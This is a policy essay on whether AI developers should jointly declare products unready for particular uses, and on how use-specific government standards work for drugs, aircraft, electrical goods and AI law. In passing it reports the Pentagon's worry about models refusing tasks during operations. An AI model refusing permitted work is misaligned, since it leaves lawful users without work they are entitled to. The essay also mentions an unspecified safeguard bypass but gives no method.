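| Testing | Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. | An outside body tests each product on this dosing task. |
| Stopping alone | If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research. | Each developer withholds its model from this use until a product built on it passes. It keeps training and selling for other uses. |
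| Stopping together | Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models. | The outside body tells the other developers and the public what went wrong. The others check their models for the same fault. |
| Investigation | Developers analyse the capability and add precautions. | Developers and hospitals run trials in which a pharmacist checks every order. |
| Resuming | Developers resume when they reach set safety thresholds. | A developer may supply a product when the outside body confirms that it meets the published standard. |

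The biggest change is in what counts as failure. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a model fails if it can do something dangerous, and work continues until a test finds a problem. A dosing product fails if it doesn't do its job well enough, so the developer has to withhold it from the start, until there is evidence that it does.

One company's failure should also affect the others less than it does in the original scheme, which makes every developer with a similar model stop. That rule is sensible if similar models are likely to share a dangerous ability. But the chatbots that Hambrick and colleagues tested on dosing differed widely in accuracy, so one product's bad result is weak evidence about another's. Each product should be able to pass on its own. This would reward the first developer to make a reliable product, whereas making every company wait for the others would let the slowest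 one hold back a better rival.

Developers also have less reason to keep research secret when a product is withheld because it isn't ready for a particular use. Alaga and Schuett propose that developers hold back research that might spread a dangerous ability. But research on why a model misjudges drug doses would help other developers fix the same fault and help hospitals avoid it.

Utah's staged benchmarks offer a model for the standard, but they cover renewals of existing prescriptions, which are safer than dose changes. A dosing standard would need to be stricter and to weigh errors by severity, since one tenfold overdose matters more than several small disagreements.

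Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, which differ in what commits the developers to it:

- In voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and no law applies, but they face public pressure to stop.
- In a pausing agreement, they sign a contract with one another. Each commits to hire a third party to run the tests, to notify the others of a failure, and to pause until it reaches the thresholds.
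- With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor. It promises to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another company's model has failed.
- With pausing requirements, a law or regulation obliges them to stop.

A joint declaration is closest to voluntary pausing if it contains no promise, and closest to a pausing agreement if it does. Felstead sees considerable risk under US competition law in a pausing agreement, little in truly voluntary pausing, and none in obeying a legal requirement to pause. For the version that uses an auditor, Felstead sees the auditor's independence as a possible defence.

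For a single use, the mutual auditor has practical advantages. Developers would not have to show confidential results to their rivals, and an outsider would decide who had passed. Given the dosing results, developers could also drop the promise to stop when another company fails.

Developers already have some of what a joint declaration would need. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks. That collaboration might give them a channel for notices of failure. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Altman has said OpenAI will do the same. But those evaluators check how a company builds and safeguards its models,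 and a declaration on drug dosing would need testers who know hospital pharmacy.

Weapons would be harder, because realistic tests need the military's help and many of the results would be secret. Axios reported that during the February talks, OpenAI wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the military used its models and advise the government on risks. These researchers could confirm that a system had failed without describing the operation to a rival company. Axios expected the Pentagon to object that this arrangement gave a private company too much influence.

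### Would a declaration without a promise be empty?

Developers could sign a declaration that a product is unready and go on selling it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in late September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Developers who only declared a product unready would be committing to even less than the accord's signatories did.

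Supporters can answer that a public admission changes what other people do. Suppose a hospital buys the overnight dosing product after three developers have called such products unready. If a patient is harmed, the hospital will struggle to persuade a court that the harm was unforeseeable. Knowing this, its purchasing department might ask for test results before buying, and its insurer might charge more or exclude the product from coverage. A patient's lawyers could also quote the declaration against any signatory that had supplied the model anyway.

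This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. Just Security warns of legal risks to companies that enable harm, yet the damage it describes in Facebook's case was to the company's reputation. Public statements by AI executives did lead to a lawsuit in September, but it was against the companies that had spoken, not a customer that had ignored them. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a claim that the companies had coordinated to slow AI development at their subscribers' expense.

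The Pentagon changed supplier after Anthropic publicly warned about autonomous weapons, so the main example from procurement suggests that a declaration would not make buyers more cautious. A hospital might be more cautious than the Pentagon because it has more to fear from regulators and malpractice claims, but that is a guess, as is the effect on insurers.

There is better evidence that public statements expose a company to criticism it cannot easily ignore. Altman's public support for Anthropic's red lines gave critics a standard for judging OpenAI's contract, and OpenAI soon tightened the wording on surveillance, though not on weapons. A declaration without a promise might therefore influence a cautious buyer or embarrass a signatory, but it would probably not stop a determined customer from making a deal with a willing supplier.

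### Would it just be marketing?

Critics already see the industry's warnings as self-promotion. After Amodei's September essay, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) described "frontier" as a word that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", meaning a barrier against competitors. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In a post quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he wrote that failing to do so would show they were after "regulatory capture", or rules written to suit themselves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

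O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, answers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that the signatories he knows are sincere. They may well be, but their employers could still profit from the warning.

A declaration that a model is not ready for one use is less flattering to its developer than the warnings these critics have in mind. Warning that a model might take over the internet implies that it is extremely powerful, while admitting that it gets too many antibiotic doses wrong gives customers a reason not to buy it. The developer might still gain a reputation for honesty or keep a newcomer out of the market, so the statement alone is not enough to establish the developer's motives.

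It would help more if the developers published their error rates, their test method and the score at which they would stop withholding the product, so that a hospital or a rival could repeat the test. If a product then passed and the developers still refused to supply it, anyone could see that they had another reason. Critics could not check Amodei's February statement on weapons in this way.

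## The case against developers deciding together

Some people think competing companies should not set the standard at all, even if they publish the test and the pass mark. Some of these critics expect the leading developers to use safety as an excuse to shut out rivals. Others think elected governments and customers should decide how to use a lawful product. Another worry is that people would go without a useful product while its makers waited for more evidence.

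### Protection for the leading companies

In September 2026 Amodei called for an exemption from competition law so that rival developers could coordinate to slow development. Andrew Ferguson responded within days. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce that law. As Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Ferguson said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would be "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". An exemption would also let incumbents stop competing with one another. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic.

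The administration has used a similar image, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which also reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators. But another senior US official wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

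Some critics oppose an antitrust exemption but accept that developers may discuss safety with each other. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" but proposes a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". One of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggested that developers work through a standard-setting organisation, which would need no exemption. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", so a standards body would need watching too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) supports coordination but calls for conditions that stop a safety agreement from becoming cover for ordinary collusion.

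Eric Miller, a technology adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that safety rules could entrench a large company. He asks readers to imagine makers of brand-name drugs designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could get through it. Independent testing of AI models would work the same way, he argues, because Anthropic can afford it and a ten-person start-up cannot. Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year in August, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, so a hypothetical $5 million test would cost it about 40 minutes' revenue. The same test might cost the start-up more than it has ever raised.

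Amodei replies that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending. Kahn adds that regulation and competition often coexist. San Francisco's restaurants have to obey food safety and labour rules, which big chains probably find easier, and the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is a good defence of public rules, but it supports a joint declaration less well, because restaurant rules are set by public authorities rather than by the largest chains.

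All of this concerns rules that impose costs on rivals. But when a developer refuses to sell, the customer's money goes to whoever will still supply the product, as Anthropic found in February. The developers also would not profit as a cartel does. Oil producers who agree to pump less can charge more for each barrel they still sell, but developers who withhold their models from unsupervised drug dosing sell nothing for that use, so they cannot gain from a higher price there.

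Giving up revenue is still weak evidence of good motives when the amount is small. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $100 million a year, or roughly 1 percent of the company's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, though the government's retaliation threatened to cost far more. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But a joint refusal would require less of each company than acting alone did, because no participant would lose ground to another. Amodei presented this as an attraction of coordinated pacing, which would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but Ferguson could quote the same words as a reason for suspicion.

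So the charge of protecting incumbents fits a plain refusal poorly, but it could fit well in some circumstances:

- **A developer sells its own version.** If it turns the dosing firm away and then launches a dosing product itself, it has used the declaration to remove a competitor. Developers should have to withhold their own products from the use as well.
- **Only large companies can afford to pass.** A newcomer with a more accurate model could remain shut out by the price of the test. The developers could pay into a fund for testing, in proportion to revenue, and open the test to anyone.
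- **Buyers apply the declaration to everyone.** A hospital might turn down a small specialist whose product works because three famous companies have called such products unready. The statement should say which models it covers.

Another difficulty is who runs the test. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors, and that banks take them seriously because of the threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries from the company's own backers, they depend on the people they are checking. If they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron, the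 energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

His objection is more damaging to general oversight of a laboratory than to a test of one use. An evaluator inside Anthropic sees things that nobody outside can check, but a dosing test can use cases that a university hospital keeps secret until the day of the test, and a second hospital can repeat it. The developers might still put pressure on whoever designs the test, but they would find it harder to hide a bad score.

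### Whether a supplier may overrule a lawful customer

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, complained that Anthropic wanted to sell AI to the department without letting it "do Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026). According to Bond and Brumfiel, he accused Amodei of trying to "personally control the US Military", and said the department would always obey the law but would not bend to the "whims of any one for-profit tech company". He had a serious point about accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, who make the law and answer for what the armed forces do, while a chief executive answers to a board and investors.

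He pointed to existing law and policy, and said that you have to "trust your military to do the right thing". The Pentagon also had practical worries about contract negotiations and about models refusing tasks during operations.

Joint action makes this objection stronger. When one company refuses, the government can buy from another. If every capable supplier refuses, they have in effect made a rule for the whole country that no legislature passed, and voters cannot remove them for it. Similarly, in medicine, if the leading developers had jointly refused to supply Utah's prescription-renewal trials, the state's permission would have had little effect.

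People who want much tighter control of AI can object on the same grounds. Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, was asked in October about the safety accord AI companies had signed at the White House. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and recalls that social media companies made similar promises a decade ago. She wants Congress to legislate, as it did for railways, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. Khan and Michael would probably disagree about almost any restriction, but neither would let the companies decide.

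Amodei accepted much of the Pentagon's argument. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he claimed that fully autonomous weapons were beyond what current technology could "safely and reliably do". This is the best reply to the argument from authority, because a seller can state the limits of its product, as a crane manufacturer does with a load rating, without claiming any power over the customer.

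The crane comparison supports only part of the reply. A manufacturer rates what its crane can lift but does not usually ask to approve each lift. Similarly, developers' knowledge of their models clearly justifies a public statement that the models are unready. To justify refusing the sale, they need a further reason, such as the ordinary freedom of a business to decide what it will agree to supply. The court that ruled for Anthropic in August said the Pentagon could choose its own supplier, and it would be odd if suppliers had no say in return. Congress could limit suppliers' freedom by passing a law compelling them to sell, and competition law may also limit it when competitors act together.

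Developers' expertise also covers only part of the decision. Suppose they find that a dosing product makes one dangerous error in every 10,000 orders. They are well placed to measure that rate, but judging whether it is acceptable takes other knowledge. A hospital knows how many errors its tired night staff make now, and a regulator can decide how much risk patients should bear. Amodei may well be right to object in principle to mass domestic surveillance, but that judgment is even further outside a developer's expertise, because building a language model does not make anyone an authority on democratic rights.

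How much developers defer to a government should depend on whether it has considered the use in question. Utah's office had examined specific products, so developers who blocked its trials would be overriding a considered public decision. For autonomous weapons, the main rule was the Pentagon's own policy, so a use could be "lawful" partly because nobody had yet passed a law on it.

### Benefits lost while a product is withheld

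Withholding a product that works also does harm, as Amodei's own history illustrates. His father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. David Sacks, the former Trump official, applies the worry to regulation and predicts "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". A joint refusal by developers could cause similar delays.

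Breast cancer screening shows what people could lose. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared this practice with AI-supported reading, in which software scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every image, but most of the lower-risk ones needed only one reader.

Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet* in January. Radiologists with AI support caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, while those without it caught 73.8 percent. False alarms were no more common with AI. The remaining cancers were found before the next screening. Out of every 1,000 cancers, screening missed 195 with AI and 262 without it, a reduction of about a quarter. Interim results had already shown a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

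The benefit to patients is less certain than these figures suggest. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings fell by only 12 percent, which was not statistically significant. Since the share of cancers that screening missed fell by a quarter, much of the improvement must have come from finding more cancers. Some of the extra cancers were probably dangerous and caught early, but others may have been slow-growing and would never have made the woman ill. Although the trial did not show that AI saved lives, it did show that radiologists using AI could do at least as good a job with much less reading, which matters a great deal in a country short of radiologists.

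Suppose the makers of such software had jointly declared, before the trial, that AI was not ready for cancer screening. If readiness means having evidence, they would have been right, because nobody had yet produced evidence of this quality. But if they had then refused to supply the software to the Swedish hospitals, the trial could not have taken place, and AI would have remained unready by that standard for as long as they kept refusing.

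The example is limited because the software in the trial was built for mammograms, whereas the developers in the weapons dispute sell general-purpose models. A declaration by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would not have directly covered the mammogram software, though a hospital board might easily have read "AI is not ready for cancer screening" as applying to every product.

"Cancer screening" is simply too broad to be a use case. It includes tasks on which the Swedish trial has very different bearing:

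| Use | What the trial shows |
|---|---|
| Software helps radiologists read mammograms | Good evidence in favour, at least where two radiologists are the norm |
| Software clears low-risk mammograms that no radiologist sees | Little, because a radiologist read every image |
| Software looks for lung cancer on chest scans | Nothing direct; it is a different image and a different disease |
| A chatbot tells a woman whether a lump needs a scan | Nothing |

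Developers could reasonably withhold their products from the second and fourth uses while supplying the first. The first two differ only in whether a radiologist looks, but a human check can greatly reduce how confident developers need to be in a product before supplying it. Suppose a dosing product would prevent four serious errors a month on a ward if it is good and cause six if it is bad. Supplying it reduces the expected number of errors only if the chance that it is good is above 60 percent. If a pharmacist checks each order and would catch five of those six errors, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Developers who are unsure about a product could therefore be right to withhold it from a ward without a pharmacist's check, but wrong to withhold it from a ward that has one.

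Developers who decide together might also be slow to admit that a product had become ready. A patient who receives a wrong dose may well sue, but a woman whose cancer went unnoticed will rarely learn that software might have found it, so nobody blames the company that withheld the software. A developer acting alone has a reason to avoid being too cautious, because a rival may win the customers it turns away. A joint agreement is meant to remove that pressure, and it would do so even after the evidence showed that the product was ready.

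Supporters can address much of this by wording a declaration carefully. A declaration on mammograms could specify the software's task and whether a radiologist reads each image. It could exempt supervised trials and lapse after a year unless the developers published new results to justify renewing it.

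## The case for government-backed standards, and how they work in other sectors

Even with a carefully worded declaration, developers are judging products they would like to sell, and a rival that never signed can ignore it. Some researchers and legislators therefore want the law to require proof of readiness before a product enters the market. Under such a rule, nobody could sell the overnight dosing product until its maker had shown a public authority, or a testing body the authority trusts, that the product met the standard.

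### What a rule adds to a promise

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares AI with medicines in *Safety first?* (2024). Drug companies help to design the trials their products must pass, but regulators have "the ultimate say" in whether a drug goes on sale. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests leading models, had no such power in 2024. It relied on developers for access, and three of the four largest had not given it the pre-release access it requested to their newest models. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that testing means little unless somebody can block a product that fails. It also wanted regulators in each sector to test finished products where they are used.

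Requiring approval can also produce evidence that nobody would otherwise collect. The AI Now Institute (2024) draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A software firm might now sell its dosing product on the strength of a good demonstration. If hospitals could not buy it without a proper trial, the firm would have to run one. A joint declaration creates the same incentive only for products built on the signatories' models.

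A rule also makes defection less attractive by adding the risk of a penalty. Under a joint promise alone, the first developer to defect wins the contract. How well a rule works depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of being caught. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for its most serious violations. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation of that state's new AI law at $1 million, which is what Anthropic was earning about every eight minutes in August.

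Emil Michael's complaint that no company should make rules for the military does not apply to rules made by Congress. Voters can remove legislators, and companies can challenge a regulator's decision in court. A law would also avoid most of the competition-law risk.

Bores and colleagues, the state legislators who asked developers in September 2026 for a shared pacing framework, also want government action. If this approach were applied to a single use, developers would withhold their products from that use while legislators and regulators wrote the standard.

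### Drugs, aircraft and electrical goods

Other industries have had such standards for decades. The American versions answer the main practical questions differently.

| | Prescription drugs | Aircraft | Electrical goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove the case | The manufacturer, before sale | The manufacturer, before the aircraft enters service | The manufacturer, if it wants a safety laboratory to list the product |
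| What evidence | Clinical trials showing that the drug is safe and works for a stated condition | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests for each item on an agreed list | Laboratory tests against a published standard, then repeated factory inspections |
| Who pays | The manufacturer pays for trials, plus a fee of about $4.3 million for a full application in fiscal year 2025 | The manufacturer pays for its tests; taxes fund most of the regulator's work | The manufacturer pays the laboratory |
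| How approval ends | The regulator withdraws it after offering a hearing, or the health secretary suspends it at once if the danger is imminent | The regulator grounds the aircraft or suspends its certificate | The laboratory withdraws its mark, and inspectors, shops or insurers may then reject the product |

**Drugs.** In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval system for AI, describes how Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to object and could not demand proof that a drug worked. Congress gave it the power to demand that proof in 1962, after the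 sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

The FDA approves a drug for an "indication", meaning a particular condition in a particular group of patients. A company needs new evidence to add another condition to the label. Drug approval is the closest match to approving AI by use case, because the regulator can also revoke approval for one use and keep it for the others. In 2008 the FDA approved the cancer drug Avastin for advanced breast cancer on early evidence. Later trials did not show that it helped women live longer, and the agency revoked that indication in 2011. Avastin stayed on sale for several other cancers. A regulator could similarly stop a model from setting doses overnight while still allowing it to write discharge letters.

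Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a condition that is not on its label, although the manufacturer generally may not promote this "off-label" use. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21 percent of the use of common drugs was off-label, and that most of this had little or no scientific support. This freedom helps patients with rare diseases, for which companies may never pay for a trial.

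Allowing off-label use would leave a much bigger gap for AI than it does for drugs. A hospital could buy a general-purpose model approved for writing letters and then use it to set doses. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label takes responsibility for each patient, but the overnight product is designed to run without a doctor checking its output. An AI rule would therefore have to restrict what hospitals do with a model as well as what developers advertise, at least where no professional checks the result.

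**Aircraft.** *Certified Safe* takes most of its design from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA and the manufacturer agree on a list of requirements for the new aircraft. The manufacturer then proposes how to show that the aircraft meets each one, carries out the tests, and submits the results for the FAA to check. A similar list would suit the dosing product well. It might cover patients whose kidney function is changing quickly, missing blood results, and hospital network failures.

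The FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf, because they know the aircraft well and the agency has too few engineers. The Boeing 737 MAX showed how badly this arrangement can fail. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the system.

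A House transportation committee investigation (2020) found that the employees checking Boeing's work for the FAA were under strain. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. Congress then tightened the rules on delegating the FAA's checks to company employees.

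An AI regulator would be strongly tempted to delegate to developers, since few outsiders understand a developer's models as well as its staff do. Approval could then become self-assessment with an official stamp, which might be worse than an open declaration by developers because hospitals would trust it more. The late change to MCAS shows another risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute worries about a "bait-and-switch" in which evaluators test one version of a model and the public gets another. Hospitals should know whether an approval covers the version they are using.

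**Electrical goods.** Government played a smaller part in making plugs and lamps safe. In 1894 the engineer William Henry Merrill founded the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Fire insurers, who were paying for the damage when wiring failed, provided the money. UL writes standards and lists products that pass. The founding arrangement did not require manufacturers to take part.

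The standards gained legal force through codes and regulations written by other bodies. A private association publishes the National Electrical Code, and states and cities adopt it as law. Building inspectors applying the code usually look for a mark from UL or another qualified laboratory. Federal workplace safety rules require the mark on many electrical products, and the government decides which laboratories qualify. Insurers can also ask for the mark.

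This route is probably the easiest to build on a joint declaration. Developers, hospitals and pharmacists could publish a dosing standard, independent laboratories could test products against it, and a health regulator could later require products to pass. Insurers would be useful because they lose money if they insure a bad product and lose business if they reject a good one. But it is much harder for them to tell whether a wrong dose killed a patient who was already very ill than to tell whether a house has burned down.

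### What current AI law says about particular uses

The European Union comes closest to regulating AI use by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. These bans are closer to permanent prohibitions than to delays until a system is ready.

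The act treats other uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assisting in robotic surgery, as high-risk. Sellers may supply AI for these uses if they meet requirements including accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Makers of most systems on the list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, may check their own compliance, but AI in some regulated products needs an outside assessment.

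The high-risk rules do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, that law entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first of the high-risk rules would have started. The rules for hiring, credit scoring and similar uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. The dosing product would probably belong to the later group, but Europe's existing medical device law would cover it in the meantime.

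One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows the EU's official standards can presume that it complies with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked two standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on how companies manage quality, appeared in October 2026. European law requires products to be accurate, but for most uses there is still no official standard to help a company show that its product is accurate enough. Raposo (2026), who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment only gave Brussels more time.

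The act also exempts AI used for military, defence and national security purposes, so it would not have settled the Pentagon dispute even if Anthropic and OpenAI had been European companies.

In the United States, the best-known state laws mostly regulate how developers manage risk. California's has been in force since January 2026 and, according to The Paypers, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A developer could comply with all three laws without showing that its model was ready to set a drug dose.

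Other state rules do concern uses, sometimes narrowly. California's Business and Professions Code section 4999.9 covers AI products whose advertising or features wrongly imply that they hold a healthcare licence. It would prohibit presenting the dosing product as a doctor, but it does not address whether the product's doses are correct.

Federal law on medical devices matters more here. The FDA's guidance distinguishes software that supports a clinician's judgment from software that replaces it, so the overnight product would probably need the agency's review. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that most AI devices so far have counted as moderate risk. Their makers generally use the 510(k) process, which requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This is usually much less demanding than the approval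 process for a new drug. Generally, only the highest-risk devices need full approval with clinical evidence.

The FDA is considering how to review devices built on general-purpose models. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal under which a model's developer could file confidential information about the model with the agency, and device makers could cite that filing in their applications. For the dosing product, the developer would report what it knows about the model's general weaknesses, and the software firm would still have to prove that its product gets doses right. The agency has also asked whether systems that act in several steps with less human review need extra scrutiny.

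### Utah's prescribing trials

Utah already gives permission one use at a time. Its earlier trials covered prescription renewals, but in October 2026 Nolla Health began a trial in which an app issues new prescriptions for acne. The app can prescribe only certain creams and other treatments applied to the skin, not isotretinoin, a stronger acne drug taken by mouth. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

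ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out how the physicians' checks loosen:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- Until the trial reaches 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
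- After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the app has referred to a person.

Besides reaching 100 or 500 patients, the app must agree with physicians in 95 percent of cases, cause no serious harm, and receive the state's written approval before it can move to the next stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a severe adverse event at any point pauses the app's independent prescribing and brings back full physician review. The first stage could easily miss rare problems. A harm that affects one patient in 100 would have a 37 percent chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients, but less than a 1 percent chance among 500.

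The company bears the burden of proof, as a drug manufacturer does. It must also carry malpractice insurance or set aside its own money for claims. Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and patients keep their right to sue. The state audits the company's figures. The company's permission lasts at most 12 months, with up to two extensions of the same length, so the trial cannot become permanent by default.

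The arrangement has improved under criticism. After the medical board protested against the Doctronic trial in April, Utah said it would involve the board more, and a working group of board members now meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals. The office has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. In encouraging early data that the state presented to the board, physicians agreed with Doctronic's recommendations as often as they agreed with one another, and its mistakes tended to be too cautious.

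*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that some physicians, including Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, want a tougher test, with prescribing systems held to standards comparable to those for human doctors. They are right that the evidence should be rigorous, but a medical licence is a poor model for permitting AI to prescribe. A licence covers a wide range of work because a competent doctor can usually be trusted to apply skills from one task to another. AI performs so unevenly across medication tasks that permission to prescribe acne creams should not extend to anything else.

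### The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models

A government can also act without a published standard. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

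The government did not publish the order. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. On 30 June, in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day.

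The worry may have been justified, since a model that helps attackers break into software could do a lot of damage in 18 days. But customers lost the models for every purpose because of a concern about one kind of use, and Anthropic had no published test from which to learn what it had to fix. By contrast, a drug company gets reasons and the offer of a hearing when its product loses approval for a particular use.

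EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that government should have this power but calls the system that emerged "arbitrary" and suspects that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic. The timing makes that suspicion understandable but does not prove it.

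The order came soon after President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for reviewing leading models. Just Security pointed out that the executive order created no licensing system, and that a compulsory one would need authority from Congress. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers now face one anyway. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary scheme's rules in August but declined to publish them. Developers cannot design products to meet rules they have not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rival companies alike.

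### Slowness, capture and limited reach

The delays in Europe support the common complaint that law moves too slowly for AI. Alec Christie, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, said in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* that regulation "could become outdated as soon as it is implemented".

Who suffers from a delay depends on whether the product can be sold in the meantime. The FDA keeps a new drug off the market while it considers it, so patients lose out if the drug is good. In Europe, people can be harmed by a bad high-risk AI product during the delay, because such products stay on the market while officials finish the standards. A joint declaration would be most useful in the European situation, as a temporary restraint until the rule takes effect, and would add much less where sellers already need approval.

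Standards can also take effect quickly when a private body writes them and a public one backs them. In late 2015 the batteries in hoverboards, a kind of self-balancing scooter, began catching fire. By February 2016 UL was accepting hoverboards for testing under a new standard, and that month the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told manufacturers and shops that it would consider boards that did not meet the standard defective. Fire risk is easier to test for than subtly wrong doses, but the same division of labour could work for AI.

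Frequent updates are a harder problem, since a regulator cannot run a new trial every time a developer changes its model. The FDA lets a medical device maker submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This works for foreseeable updates, such as retraining on data from more patients, but probably not for replacing the underlying model.

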